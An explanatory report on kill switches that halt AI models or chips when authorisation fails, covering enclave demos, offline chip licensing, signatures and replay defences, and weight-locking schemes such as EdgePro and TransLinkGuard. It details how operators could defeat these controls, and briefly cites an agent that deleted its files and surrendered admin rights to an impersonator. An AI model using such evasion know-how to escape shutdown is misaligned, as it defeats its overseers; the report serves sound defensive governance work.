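# Kill switches that stop an AI model when authorisation fails

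## What these switches are and the security ideas they rest on

An authorisation-based kill switch lets an AI model run only while its machine holds a valid, recently renewed permission. If the permission expires or the check on it fails, part or all of the model's computation stops. Engineers have built at least one small demonstration, and Intel sells processors with some functions locked behind paid licences. Versions for large AI chips are mostly proposals.

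The demonstration is called AIGovTool. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, built it with Mithril Security, a start-up specialising in secure hardware. Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a custodian that owns a valuable model and a borrower that wants to run it on the borrower's own server. The custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

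The borrower starts a server whose Intel processor contains an enclave, a walled-off area that the rest of the machine should not be able to read or alter. The enclave sends the custodian cryptographic proof of the code it has loaded. The custodian checks the proof, then sends the model, encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The custodian also limits the number of queries, and before running each one, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has some left. Once the user has used them all, the enclave requests more, which the custodian can grant or deny. If the custodian denies the request, the model stops answering, even though the weights, processor and power supply are all on the borrower's premises. The model also stops if the custodian turns off its server, because the enclave runs no query without approval.

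The demonstration used COVIDNet, a medical classifier, rather than a large language model. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's own account, calls the result "not necessarily deployable as is" because running on ordinary Intel processors limits performance and certain hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. The demonstration therefore shows that AIGovTool's logic works when nobody tampers with the hardware, but it is weak evidence that the tool would stop a borrower willing to take the server apart.

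In terms that apply to all such designs, the borrower is the operator, who runs the model and physically holds the machine it runs on. The custodian is the authoriser, who holds the keys that produce valid permissions. The runtime is the software and hardware that execute the trained model, as distinct from its weights. In AIGovTool, the check is in the runtime, inside the enclave's code.

A licence is a cryptographically signed message that permits a stated amount of computation on a stated device. AIGovTool stores no licences, because the enclave contacts the custodian for every query. Most proposals for AI chips instead give the device a licence that it can keep and gradually use up. The example licence in Petrie's (2024) *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* allows one named chip 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up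 in a little under six days.

### What else people call a kill switch

By 2026, "kill switch" could mean several quite different things, and a buyer or legislator who does not distinguish between them can easily end up with the wrong one.

The term "kill switch" often refers to a company cutting off a service it hosts itself. For example, Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that a monitor alerts OpenAI's staff when an agent (a program that uses a model to take actions) appears to be doing something dangerous. The responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The staff might not react in time, but the company controls the machines, so it doesn't have to overcome a hostile operator.

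Security companies also use "kill switch" to mean revoking an agent's credentials, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) defines as the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product named Agent Kill Switch. According to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, an administrator who quarantines an agent blocks its identity at the model proxy, the gateway through which the agent reaches a model. The administrator can undo this in seconds. MuleSoft advertises that everything else keeps running. That is sensible in an office, but it also shows that the product does not halt the model.

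Okta, which manages logins for businesses, similarly promises a "kill switch" that instantly revokes all of an agent's access tokens (short-lived digital passes). According to its support page, however, an administrator has to disable three separate records by hand. The agent can then obtain no new tokens, but existing ones stay valid until they expire unless someone explicitly revokes them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal scheme in which withdrawing an agent's authority also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents to which the agent has passed work.

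All of this governs what a model can reach. An operator who holds the weights and a suitable server still has a working model after every outside service has blocked it. Licences and enclaves address the harder problem of halting the computation itself on a machine that somebody else holds. Political usage blurs the line further. A bill that two members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026 applies the term "kill switch" to a government order telling a company to turn a model off.

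### Why permission has to keep arriving

The obvious design is a remote "off" command. For it to work, the command has to reach the machine, and software on the machine has to act on it. An operator who wants to keep the machine running can block the command by unplugging a network cable, filtering the traffic or putting the server in a shielded room, or can replace the software that acts on it. The sender may not find out, because a machine stops responding whether it has been shut down or disconnected.

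A model can be disconnected from its developer without any hostile intent. Many sensitive networks are air-gapped, meaning they have no link to the internet. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models, and no technical ability to shut them down, once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The filing is one litigant's account, and Anthropic had good reason to stress how little control it kept because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. The claim is still plausible, because a developer with no connection to a machine cannot send it a command.

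A dead-man's switch for AI stops the machine unless permission keeps arriving, so no "off" signal is needed. The name comes from railways, where a train brakes unless the driver keeps a pedal or handle pressed. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) groups dead-man's controls with emergency-stop buttons and reactor scram rods, and observes that in each case the ability to halt a process belongs to its environment rather than to the process itself. Petrie writes that regulators can revoke the use of an AI chip, even an air-gapped one, simply by not issuing new licences.

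An operator can't get around this kind of switch by blocking messages, because the model stops when permission doesn't arrive. The operator would have to forge a permission, reuse an old one, or make the machine skip the check. Nearly all the security tools in these designs guard against one of those three attacks.

The drawback of this inversion is that a machine with six days of stored permission can run for six more days after the authoriser changes its mind. AIGovTool avoids the delay by checking at every query, but it then depends on a live connection, so a broken cable or a crashed server at the custodian's end stops even an honest borrower. Engineers say that a system fails closed if it stops when it cannot complete the check. A system that fails open keeps running, so an operator can defeat it by pulling out the cable.

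### Where the licensed chip came from

The idea of putting such a check into AI chips took its present form on 8 January 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. They proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data centre chip. The module would check that the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where one applied, a current operating licence (a key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically). Without these, it would stop the chip from operating.

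In the same year, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a closely related mechanism called offline licensing. It is "offline" because the chip needs a fresh licence from time to time but no standing connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, sets out the components. Besides the licence, the mechanism needs a meter that records how much of the allowance the chip has used, for example by counting clock cycles or data moved to memory. It also needs a throttling action, which shuts the chip down or reduces its capacity once the allowance is gone.

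CNAS intended the licensed chip for a near-term use, enforcing export controls, because a smuggled chip that stops within days is worth little to the smuggler. The permission therefore attaches to the hardware, and withholding it stops whatever the chip is running, whether a dangerous model or a weather simulation. AIGovTool attaches the permission to one model and leaves the rest of the borrower's server alone. Anyone specifying a switch has to decide whether it should stop the hardware or only one model.

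Later writers widened the purpose of offline licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as a way for governments or international bodies to pause large training runs even after the chips have left their possession. Petrie worked out a version for existing chips that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes moving the check into thousands of small circuits on the chip.

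These AI-specific designs are proposals, but the technologies they would combine are already sold commercially. O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel On Demand requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel's processors. A government might gain a military advantage by bypassing a licence on AI chips, so it would presumably try harder than a customer trying to save money on an Intel processor.

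### Stopping forged and reused permissions

An unauthenticated command is dangerous whether it tells a system to stop or to act. *The Law of Stop* describes a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A switch needs a way to tell the authoriser from an impostor, and the standard method is a public-key signature.

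The authoriser has two matching keys. It signs messages with the private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone may hold the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to make them. A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, shows how this is possible. Suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the message 4, the authoriser computes 4<sup>7</sup> mod 33, the remainder when 4<sup>7</sup> is divided by 33, and gets 16. The chip receives the message 4 with the signature 16, computes 16<sup>3</sup> mod 33, gets 4 and accepts. If the operator changes the message to 5, the chip's calculation still gives 4, which does not match the message, so the chip rejects the licence.

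The operator would need the 7 to sign the altered message properly, and deriving it means factoring 33 into 3 × 11. That is easy for a number this small, but real systems use numbers of 600 digits or more, which no publicly known method can factor on existing computers.

The operator can read the public key inside the chip without learning how to write licences. But the operator must not be able to replace it with their own key, because the chip would then accept licences they had signed. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want the public key stored in memory that nobody can modify. Each licence must also name its device, or one genuine licence would work on many chips.

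A signature proves who wrote a message, but not when. If an authoriser grants a licence in March and refuses one in April, the operator still has the March file, and its signature is still valid. Feeding that file to the chip again is called a replay attack.

One defence is a nonce, a number used once. The chip generates a random number, say 83119, and includes it in its request. The authoriser signs a reply containing 83119, and the chip accepts only a reply with that number in it. The chip generates a new number for its next request, so a copy of the old reply is useless. The exchange doesn't need a network connection, because someone can carry the request out of an air-gapped building on a memory stick and bring the reply back the same way.

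The other defence is a one-way counter, a stored number that can only increase. The authoriser numbers its licences for each chip. A chip that has used licence 12 will accept 13 and reject 12, without having to send a request first. This works only if the operator cannot reset the memory that holds the counter. With ordinary flash memory, an operator might save a copy of the contents before using a licence and restore it afterwards, leaving the chip with no record of the use. Some chips contain fuses that burn permanently, which makes a counter much harder to wind back. Each fuse works only once, though, so O'Gara and colleagues consider this practical only for rare events, such as activating a new licence.

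### Keeping the check in place

Signatures give no protection if the operator can remove the code that checks them. In many designs that code is firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. The usual protection is secure boot, a start-up check that lets a chip load only firmware signed by its maker. Phones already use it. CNAS (December 2024) gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a module that lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on iPhones and MacBooks.

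Secure boot alone does not stop an operator from returning to older firmware signed by the maker, which matters a great deal for chips already in use. If version 7 of a chip's firmware introduces the licence check, version 6 lacks the check but still has a genuine signature, so secure boot would accept it. Rollback protection prevents this with a one-way counter that stores the lowest version the chip may load. Once the counter reaches 7, version 6 will not start. Nvidia's product documentation for its H100 chip, which Petrie cites, lists both features. Neither helps if version 7 itself contains a flaw, which the operator can exploit until the maker issues version 8 and somebody raises the counter on that chip.

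A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor that protects a program while it runs. The rest of the machine should not be able to read or change the code and data inside it. The enclave in AIGovTool is a TEE. Cloud companies use TEEs so that customers can process private data on rented servers without the company seeing it.

TEEs usually come with attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. The device signs with its own private key, and the manufacturer keeps a register of the matching public keys. In AIGovTool, attestation lets the custodian safely hand over the model. If the borrower had edited the enclave's code to remove the budget check, the attestation would have shown different code and the custodian would have kept the weights. According to CNAS, Google similarly uses on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely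 that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Attestation gives the authoriser grounds for withholding a permission or a model, but it does not stop anything by itself.

Manufacturers developed most of these tools to protect a machine's owner from outsiders, or a cloud customer from a host that might look at their data. With a kill switch, the attacker may be the machine's owner, with years of undisturbed access to it. O'Gara and colleagues write that the physical security of current TEEs does not address untrusted hardware operators. CNAS takes much the same view of commercial security features in general when a well-resourced attacker has physical access to the hardware. How much this matters depends on who the operator is and what the switch has to prevent.

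## Stating what must stop, and against whom

Very different designs could meet the requirement "the operator must not be able to run the model without permission". One might encrypt the model, while another might lock every chip in the building. Whoever writes the requirement should first decide what the switch protects and who is likely to attack it, and then put numbers on both.

### Locking the weights or locking the chips

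A lock on the weights, such as AIGovTool's, withholds one model, while a lock on the chips stops whatever the hardware is running.

The difference matters most when a lock fails. Suppose a developer sends an encrypted model to a data centre with 10,000 approved chips, each of which can decrypt it. An attacker who defeats the protection on one chip can save the weights as an ordinary file, copy it as often as they like and run it on any suitable machine. The developer cannot take the file back, and the protection on the other 9,999 chips no longer matters. RAND writes in its work on securing model weights that stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

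If each chip has its own lock, an attacker who wants 10,000 working chips has to defeat 10,000 locks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) similarly says that stealing data might take one compromised device, while evading a licence requirement might mean modifying thousands or millions.

Suppose a physical attack works on one chip in a hundred and ruins the rest. An attacker with 500 chips has a 99.3% chance of extracting the weights at least once (1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>). If the attacker wanted to unlock the chips instead, they would end up with about five working ones.

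This asymmetry holds only for attacks that someone has to repeat on every device. A flaw in the firmware that checks licences might let an attacker unlock a whole fleet with one piece of software. Anyone who steals the authoriser's private key can sign licences for every chip that accepts that key, which is why *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests different keys for different batches of chips. A requirement for a chip lock should therefore limit how many chips one flaw or stolen key can unlock.

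Chip locks would also take years to arrive. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add new security hardware, and that older chips would stay useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A lock on the weights avoids most of that wait because only the devices that will hold the model need to support it.

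However, a lock on the weights does not protect the knowledge of how to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people, and that some of it can leak in a brief conversation. A state that loses access to a leased model might train its own, and only a lock on the chips could prevent that. Using both locks can also provide protection if one fails, since stolen weights still need chips to run on.

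### Who might attack the switch

A compliant customer doesn't want to defeat the switch, but it will still lose network connections, replace broken parts and perhaps employ somebody who wants to steal the weights. Its main concern is that the switch might stop legitimate work.

Some customers will only appear to comply. Petrie and Aarne consider that AI developers under domestic regulation might cheat covertly, and point to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees were involved in modifying cars to pass emissions tests they should have failed. Fear of whistleblowers would keep most such schemes small, though a company could report a few tampered chips as lost. Ansari expects commercial cheaters to look mostly for software weaknesses, and thinks current techniques can in principle deal with those.

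Thieves and smugglers keep chips where no inspector will visit. They usually want cheap computing power, so the switch succeeds if unlocking a chip costs more than the chip is worth to them.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly considers a covert non-state opponent with about $1 billion and considerable hardware expertise. The design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If the opponent spent its whole budget on unlocking 10,000 chips, it could spend $100,000 on each, so a lock that costs $20,000 per chip to defeat would not stop it. Most of the expense may come from learning how to unlock the first chip, so the requirement should also set a minimum cost for unlocking the ten-thousandth.

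The paper's harder case is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a state may have helped to design or manufacture the hardware, and may know of secret weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie and Aarne imagine it assigning thousands of specialists to find flaws, then systematically disabling the locks. Ansari considers it economically implausible even for a state to edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during manufacturing, which would spread through an entire production run. Nobody has tested these judgements, because there is no working prototype to attack. Until there is one, a cautious buyer should plan for both kinds of attack.

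### When evidence of tampering is enough

A covert opponent has something to lose if inspectors discover its cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying AI agreements between rival states, uses a rule from Aumann and Lindell's work in cryptography. Under this rule, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. If a company would gain $100 million by cheating and lose $500 million if caught, inspectors need a more than 20% chance of catching it.

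This reverses the defender's usual disadvantage. A defender normally loses after one successful breach, but a covert opponent loses if inspectors catch it once, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.)

Tamper-evident seals are much better at exposing large-scale tampering than small-scale tampering. If an operator has tampered with 10,000 of its 100,000 sealed chips, and the seals reliably show tampering, inspectors who check 50 chips at random have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one broken seal. If the operator has tampered with only ten chips, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Seals therefore suit a lock on chips, which an opponent has to attack on a large scale. They are much less useful for a lock on weights, because the opponent needs to tamper with only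 one chip and will already have the weights by the time anyone finds the broken seal.

Seals also work only if somebody inspects them, and CNAS thinks tamper evidence could be sufficient where occasional physical inspections are possible. Inspectors can't check the smuggler's chips, and probably can't check the billion-dollar project's if they are in a building nobody knows about, so the switch has to stop both physically.

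Even with inspections, deterrence weakens if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction. The working draft notes that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a random memory error. An authoriser who treats every error as cheating will soon wreck the agreement, so both sides need to agree beforehand how to investigate errors. The opponent can also practise in secret on a replica until an attack works reliably. The working-paper version, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, therefore treats guards and inspections as prerequisites and doesn't rely on seals alone.

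An opponent who acts openly, such as a state that has expelled the inspectors and announced that it is keeping the chips, no longer cares about discovery, and broken seals would reveal nothing new. Petrie and Aarne therefore want hardware that disables itself before an attacker can bypass the check, whenever the purpose is to guarantee how somebody will use chips in future.

Ansari instead recommends tamper evidence as the standard for states, by analogy with nuclear inspections. That is reasonable for verifying a treaty whose members want to appear compliant, but wrong for a kill switch meant to work after a member has left. Fully preventing tampering may not be possible either. According to the working draft, it is doubtful that anyone will soon be able to guarantee tamper resistance against a highly capable opponent. Against an open state, a requirement for a lock on chips is more realistic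 if it specifies a delay, such as "no more than 1,000 chips unlocked in the first year", than if it demands an unbreakable lock.

### Putting numbers on success

The time to stop should run from the authoriser's decision to the last useful computation. How short it needs to be depends on the danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days, so a switch that took six days to act could still stop a similar training run before most of the work was done. But six days is far too long if a model is already breaking into other people's computers.

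"Stop" also needs a definition. Under RAND's offline licensing, as Ansari describes it, a chip with an expired licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. An operator with 10,000 expired chips would still have the equivalent of 100 licensed ones.

The limit on how many chips an opponent can unlock should also depend on the harm to be prevented. The goal of protecting against 10,000 or more unlocked chips would cover a training run like that of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which used 16,000 chips, but not one like DeepSeek-V3's, which used 2,048. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a limit based on training may be far too high if the danger comes from use.

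A limit on false halts is hard to meet because one failed chip can interrupt a training run spread across thousands. Petrie and Aarne report that a Meta training run on 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days without any kill switch. For a switch to add no more than 1% to that total, it would have to cause fewer than five false halts across all the chips in the same period, or about one per chip every 500 years. A tamper sensor that permanently disables the chip needs an even stricter limit, since the operator can't just restart the work.

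The requirement should also cover cost. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers could bear cost increases of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with high-level support.

### Protecting the operator from the switch

Operators have good reason to fear a circuit that can stop their computers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* sets a security goal that nobody can use the security blocks to halt legitimate work, secretly send out data or manipulate computations. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might plant a backdoor that shuts down a rival's chips on a signal or a timer. The state could also introduce subtle errors that hold back the rival's research, much as the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

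In the security-block design, a licence request sends out roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces. Even if the request is honest, the operator of an air-gapped site may worry that some of these supposedly random numbers conceal its data. The requirement should limit how much information leaves the site and let the operator's own experts examine the design.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests two further protections. The tamper sensor would have no remote trigger. The chip could also continue some permitted work, such as small-scale computing, after its licence expires. This would limit the authoriser's power over the operator, but the switch would no longer stop everything. The requirement therefore has to specify which computations the authoriser may never halt.

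### Two worked requirements

Suppose a developer leases one model to a foreign data centre and publishes the weights of another for anyone to download. The data centre's operator is an honest customer today, but the host government could seize the building next year. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Leased model | Openly published weights |
|---|---|---|
| What must stop | The leased model only; the customer's other work continues | All computation beyond a small baseline on unlicensed chips |
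| Opponent | A state that openly seizes the servers | Smugglers and covert projects |
| Time to stop | One hour | Seven days |
| Devices an opponent may defeat | None, if defeating one reveals the weights | Fewer than 1,000 |
| False halts | At most one hour of lost service a year | At most one per chip every 500 years |
| Protection for the operator | The developer cannot read queries or alter answers | Small clusters always run |

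For the leased model, the lock should be on the weights, and the hardware must erase its keys before the host government can extract them. Petrie and colleagues call this arrangement controlled deployment. They cite a US export rule, announced in January 2025, that would have required certain foreign data centres to protect weights even from rogue employees with physical access. The target of zero compromised devices follows from the asymmetry, but no test can prove that a design meets it. A developer that could not tolerate the theft of a particular model should not send that model to the data centre.

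A lock on the weights cannot stop the published model, because anyone may already have an unencrypted copy. Ansari notes that developers cannot recall or patch open-weight models after release. The remaining option is a lock on the chips, but it cannot easily single out the published model. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves licences for specific weights to future work. Even with such licences, an operator could easily evade a list of banned models by altering the weights slightly so that they no longer matched the list.

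A list of approved models would be harder to evade, since the chip would not run any model that wasn't on it, but every researcher with a new model would have to ask for permission. Petrie and colleagues warn that irrevocable approvals are risky, because people may discover a model's dangers only long after its release.

The chip lock also has no effect on chips without locks. Petrie and colleagues expect determined groups will always be able to find some, and consider restrictions on very small-scale computing largely futile. The requirement for published weights can therefore limit how many copies somebody runs on new, locked hardware, but it cannot guarantee that nobody runs a single copy on an old machine.

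## Locking the model so that it computes wrongly without permission

The leased model in the worked requirement needs a lock on its weights. Designs for such locks differ mainly in how much of the model's computation depends on permission. In the weakest design, the operator holds a complete model, and a program checks a licence before running it. In stronger designs, the operator's copy gives wrong answers unless a protected part of the machine performs a secret step.

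Almost all of the researchers behind these designs wanted to prevent theft by making a model useless to anyone who copies it from a device. A kill switch also has to stop an operator who received the model legitimately and has run it for months. An anti-theft design works as a kill switch only if the protected part itself needs permission that expires, and most published designs lack that feature.

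### A licence test in ordinary software

The simplest lock is a few lines of code in the program that loads the model. The program reads a licence file, checks its signature and date, and exits if either is wrong. This takes almost no effort to add, and it will stop an honest operator who has forgotten to renew the licence.

It does little against anyone else, because the weights on the disk are complete. An operator who controls the machine can edit the program to skip the test, or load the weights with a different program.

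A better version makes the weights depend on a key. *SoK*, a survey of security for AI models on phones (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), describes MMGuard, a 2021 tool that does this for Android apps. MMGuard packs the weights of selected layers so that they unpack correctly only with a key derived from the signatures of the app and its owner. A thief who moves the model into another app therefore gets poor predictions. At start-up, MMGuard also checks the model against a stored hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and aborts if the model has changed.

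MMGuard worked on 37 of the 43 apps in its tests and lengthened start-up by 50–69%, or 449 milliseconds on average. However, the code that generates the key and unpacks the weights is ordinary software on the phone, and Huang and colleagues warn that an attacker can reverse engineer or alter it. The key also depends on who signed the app, and the signer doesn't change when a lease ends.

### Encrypted weights and a key released on approval

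The authoriser can send the model's weights encrypted and release the key only after approving the machine or the user. Without the key, the operator cannot use the weights, even with full control of the machine. For a model that has not yet run, encryption is about as strong as a kill switch can be.

Once the authoriser approves, something must decrypt the weights so that the processor can multiply by the real values. If the decrypted weights end up in ordinary memory, the operator can save a copy and never ask for permission again.

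In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) tested this on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer whose main processor and AI accelerator share one memory. With administrator rights, which operators normally have on their own machines, Naskar recovered the weights of three models byte for byte without exploiting a software flaw. Encrypting the model file can therefore control who starts using a model, but it is a poor way to cut off someone already using it.

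The obvious remedy is to decrypt the weights only inside a TEE, as AIGovTool does on a server. Offline Model Guard, a 2020 design that Huang and colleagues describe, does much the same on phones. But the TEE then has to do all the computing, which is a serious burden for a large model. Much of the later research tries to avoid this by protecting only a small part of the computation.

### Training a model to need a password

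EdgePro puts the lock into the model during training. Chen, Zheng and colleagues designed it for small devices that would take too long to decrypt a whole model (*Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization*, 2023).

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron passes a number, its activation, to the next layer. EdgePro randomly picks some neurons in each layer (5% in the main tests) as "authorisation neurons". It replaces each one's activation with a secret value and multiplies each layer's output by a secret scale factor. The positions of the authorisation neurons, their secret values and the scale factors together form the password.

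Suppose a layer produces the activations 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, and the middle neuron has a secret value of 0.3. If we ignore the scale factor, an authorised run replaces 0.9 with the secret value and passes on 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. An unauthorised run passes on the original activations, and the network has been trained to answer wrongly when the secret value is missing.

Chen and colleagues split the training data in half and gave one half random wrong labels. The training program then alternated between the halves, setting the password for the correctly labelled examples and removing it for the wrongly labelled ones.

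EdgePro was tested on twelve image classifiers. ResNet-18, a widely used one, normally identified 87.28% of pictures correctly on a test with ten kinds of object. With EdgePro, it scored 87.10% with the password and 11.71% without it, while guessing would score about 10%. Eleven of the twelve models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy in authorised use, and the other lost 3.25 points.

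Chen and colleagues say that EdgePro made the models 36.5% slower on average, although the four timings they list give an average closer to 47%. VGG-19 slowed the most, taking more than twice as long as the unprotected model.

The EdgePro paper also reports attacks on its own locks. On a small classifier of handwritten digits with a single authorisation neuron, a search found a working substitute for the password in 16 seconds to 28 minutes. With two, the search took 13 hours if the attacker knew which layers to search, and otherwise ran out of time. Since a normal EdgePro model has many more authorisation neurons, searching for the whole password looks hopeless.

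Removing the neurons that seemed least important worked better on the digit classifier, raising its unauthorised accuracy from 11% to as much as 62%. With the same attack, accuracy never exceeded 8% on models for the two hardest image collections. These results are encouraging for larger models, but the tests covered image classifiers and networks that sort scientific papers, not language models.

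For a kill switch, the bigger problem is that an authorised run has to use the password. Chen and colleagues encrypt it in storage, but they assume that an attacker can read the device's memory at any time. Unless a TEE applies the password, an operator could presumably record it on the first day of a lease and keep using it afterwards. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) make this objection to key-based locks in general in *TransLinkGuard*, since anyone can copy the model and the key together once the owner has handed over the key.

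Keeping the secret in protected hardware makes that copying harder, and the secret can be very small. Huang and colleagues report that NNSplitter, which moves a few essential values into trusted hardware, reduced a model's accuracy in unauthorised use to 10% by protecting only 0.002% of its weights. But they warn that such designs have to reconstruct the original function during authorised use, which may expose the secret.

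### Keeping a secret step inside a TEE

TransLinkGuard keeps the model's weights rearranged the whole time they are on the operator's graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does most of a language model's arithmetic. A trusted execution environment (TEE) rearranges the data to match.

Li and colleagues did not put the whole model in the TEE because, according to earlier work they cite, that would make it about 50 times slower. The slowdown occurs because a TEE on an ordinary processor cannot use the GPU. Other researchers had tried running a few layers in the TEE and the rest on the GPU, but an attacker could copy the layers on the GPU and retrain the missing ones with fairly little effort.

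The method relies on a permutation matrix, P, which puts a list of numbers into a different order. Its transpose, P<sup>T</sup>, puts them back, so PP<sup>T</sup> has no effect. Suppose a layer should multiply an input x by weights W. The owner gives the operator P<sup>T</sup>W, and the TEE supplies xP. The GPU then computes:

(xP)(P<sup>T</sup>W) = x(PP<sup>T</sup>)W = xW

For example, let x = (1, 2, 3), let W be the column (4, 5, 6), and let P swap the first and third entries. The correct answer is 1×4 + 2×5 + 3×6 = 32. The operator's GPU holds the rearranged weights (6, 5, 4). If the TEE supplies the rearranged input (3, 2, 1), the GPU gets 3×6 + 2×5 + 1×4, which is also 32. Without the TEE, the operator can only feed in (1, 2, 3), which gives 1×6 + 2×5 + 3×4 = 28.

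A language model repeats the operation with thousands of numbers in layer after layer, so even errors of this size build up. There are also far more possible orders. A list of 4,096 numbers, the width of the layers in Meta's LLaMA model, can be arranged in 4,096! ways, a number with about 13,000 digits. An attacker couldn't find the right order by guessing, though a cleverer attack might still work.

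Li and colleagues designed the lock for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer layer has an attention block, which combines information from different parts of the text, followed by a block that processes each position separately. Every layer has its own secret order. If P is the order for the current layer and R the order for the next one, the calculation goes as follows:

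1. The attention block receives its input as xP. Its first weights are in the form P<sup>T</sup>W, so P cancels out as in the example. The owner has also rearranged the columns of its last weights, so the result y leaves the block as yP.
2. The second block's first weights, A, are in the form P<sup>T</sup>A. P cancels again, and the GPU obtains an intermediate list of numbers, a.
3. The second block's remaining weights, B, are in the form R<sup>T</sup>B, so the GPU cannot use a directly. The TEE adds a list of random numbers, m, called a mask, and returns (a + m)R.
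4. The GPU multiplies this by R<sup>T</sup>B and gets aB + mB.
5. The TEE subtracts mB, which somebody has computed in advance, and puts aB into the order R. It puts y into the same order, combines the two and passes the result to the next layer.

The model's first input and final output are in their normal order, so an authorised user notices nothing unusual. An operator without the TEE cannot compute any layer correctly.

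The mask hides the secret order. In the small example, anyone who saw (1, 2, 3) enter the TEE and (3, 2, 1) come out would recognise the swap. Suppose the TEE first adds the mask (5, 1, 2), giving (6, 3, 5), and then swaps the ends to give (5, 3, 6). The GPU multiplies this by (6, 5, 4) and gets 69. The mask contributes 5×4 + 1×5 + 2×6 = 37, and subtracting it leaves the correct answer, 32. The TEE uses a new mask for the next request, so the same input produces different numbers. Li and colleagues took the idea from the one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message and must never be reused.

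Each new mask also needs its own mB, which takes as much arithmetic to compute as the multiplication on the GPU. Li and colleagues suggest that the TEE or the model's provider could compute it beforehand. This would avoid delaying the user's answer, but it would not reduce the total arithmetic.

### How well TransLinkGuard did in tests

Li and colleagues tested five language models on seven sets of tasks. They simulated a thief who copied all the weights visible on the GPU, then tried to repair the model by training it on about 1% of the original training data. For comparison, they simulated another thief who had only the model's general structure, as if the entire model were inside a TEE, and called this the black-box baseline.

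The table gives the accuracy of the stolen model in some of these tests. A good defence keeps it close to the baseline.

| Model and task | No protection | TransLinkGuard | Black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, judging whether a review is positive | 94.03% | 70.76% | 75.80% |
| GPT-2, judging whether one sentence follows from another | 81.04% | 47.81% | 35.17% |
| ChatGLM-6B, medical questions | 69.50% | 0.00% | 1.00% |
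| LLaMA2-7B, school mathematics | 42.68% | 0.47% | 1.04% |
| LLaMA2-7B, reading comprehension | 68.34% | 6.91% | 4.51% |

Across all the tests, the thief's accuracy against TransLinkGuard averaged 1.01 times the baseline. Four earlier schemes allowed between 1.73 and 2.23 times the baseline, and an unprotected model allowed 2.50 times. Some of TransLinkGuard's individual results were weaker than its average, such as GPT-2's. The baseline is necessary because a thief can get three-quarters of the answers right on the review task without seeing any weights.

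A thief who understood the method and trained a replacement for the TEE's step did somewhat better. The stolen LLaMA2-7B scored 5.29% on school mathematics, about five times the baseline but far below the original model.

The lock had almost no effect on authorised users' results. LLaMA2-7B scored exactly the same with and without it on all four of its tasks, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.02 percentage points.

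The evidence on speed is less convincing. TransLinkGuard's TEE performed less than 0.1% of the arithmetic, compared with 3% to 38% under the earlier schemes, but Li and colleagues counted operations and did not systematically measure running time. Counting operations leaves out the delay from exchanging data between the GPU and the TEE in every layer. Huang and colleagues report that in ArrowCloak, a 2025 scheme that also uses a TEE to correct results from disguised weights, these corrections took up 40.7% of the running time. TransLinkGuard's overhead could be much lower, but supporting the claim that it is negligible would require measuring running time.

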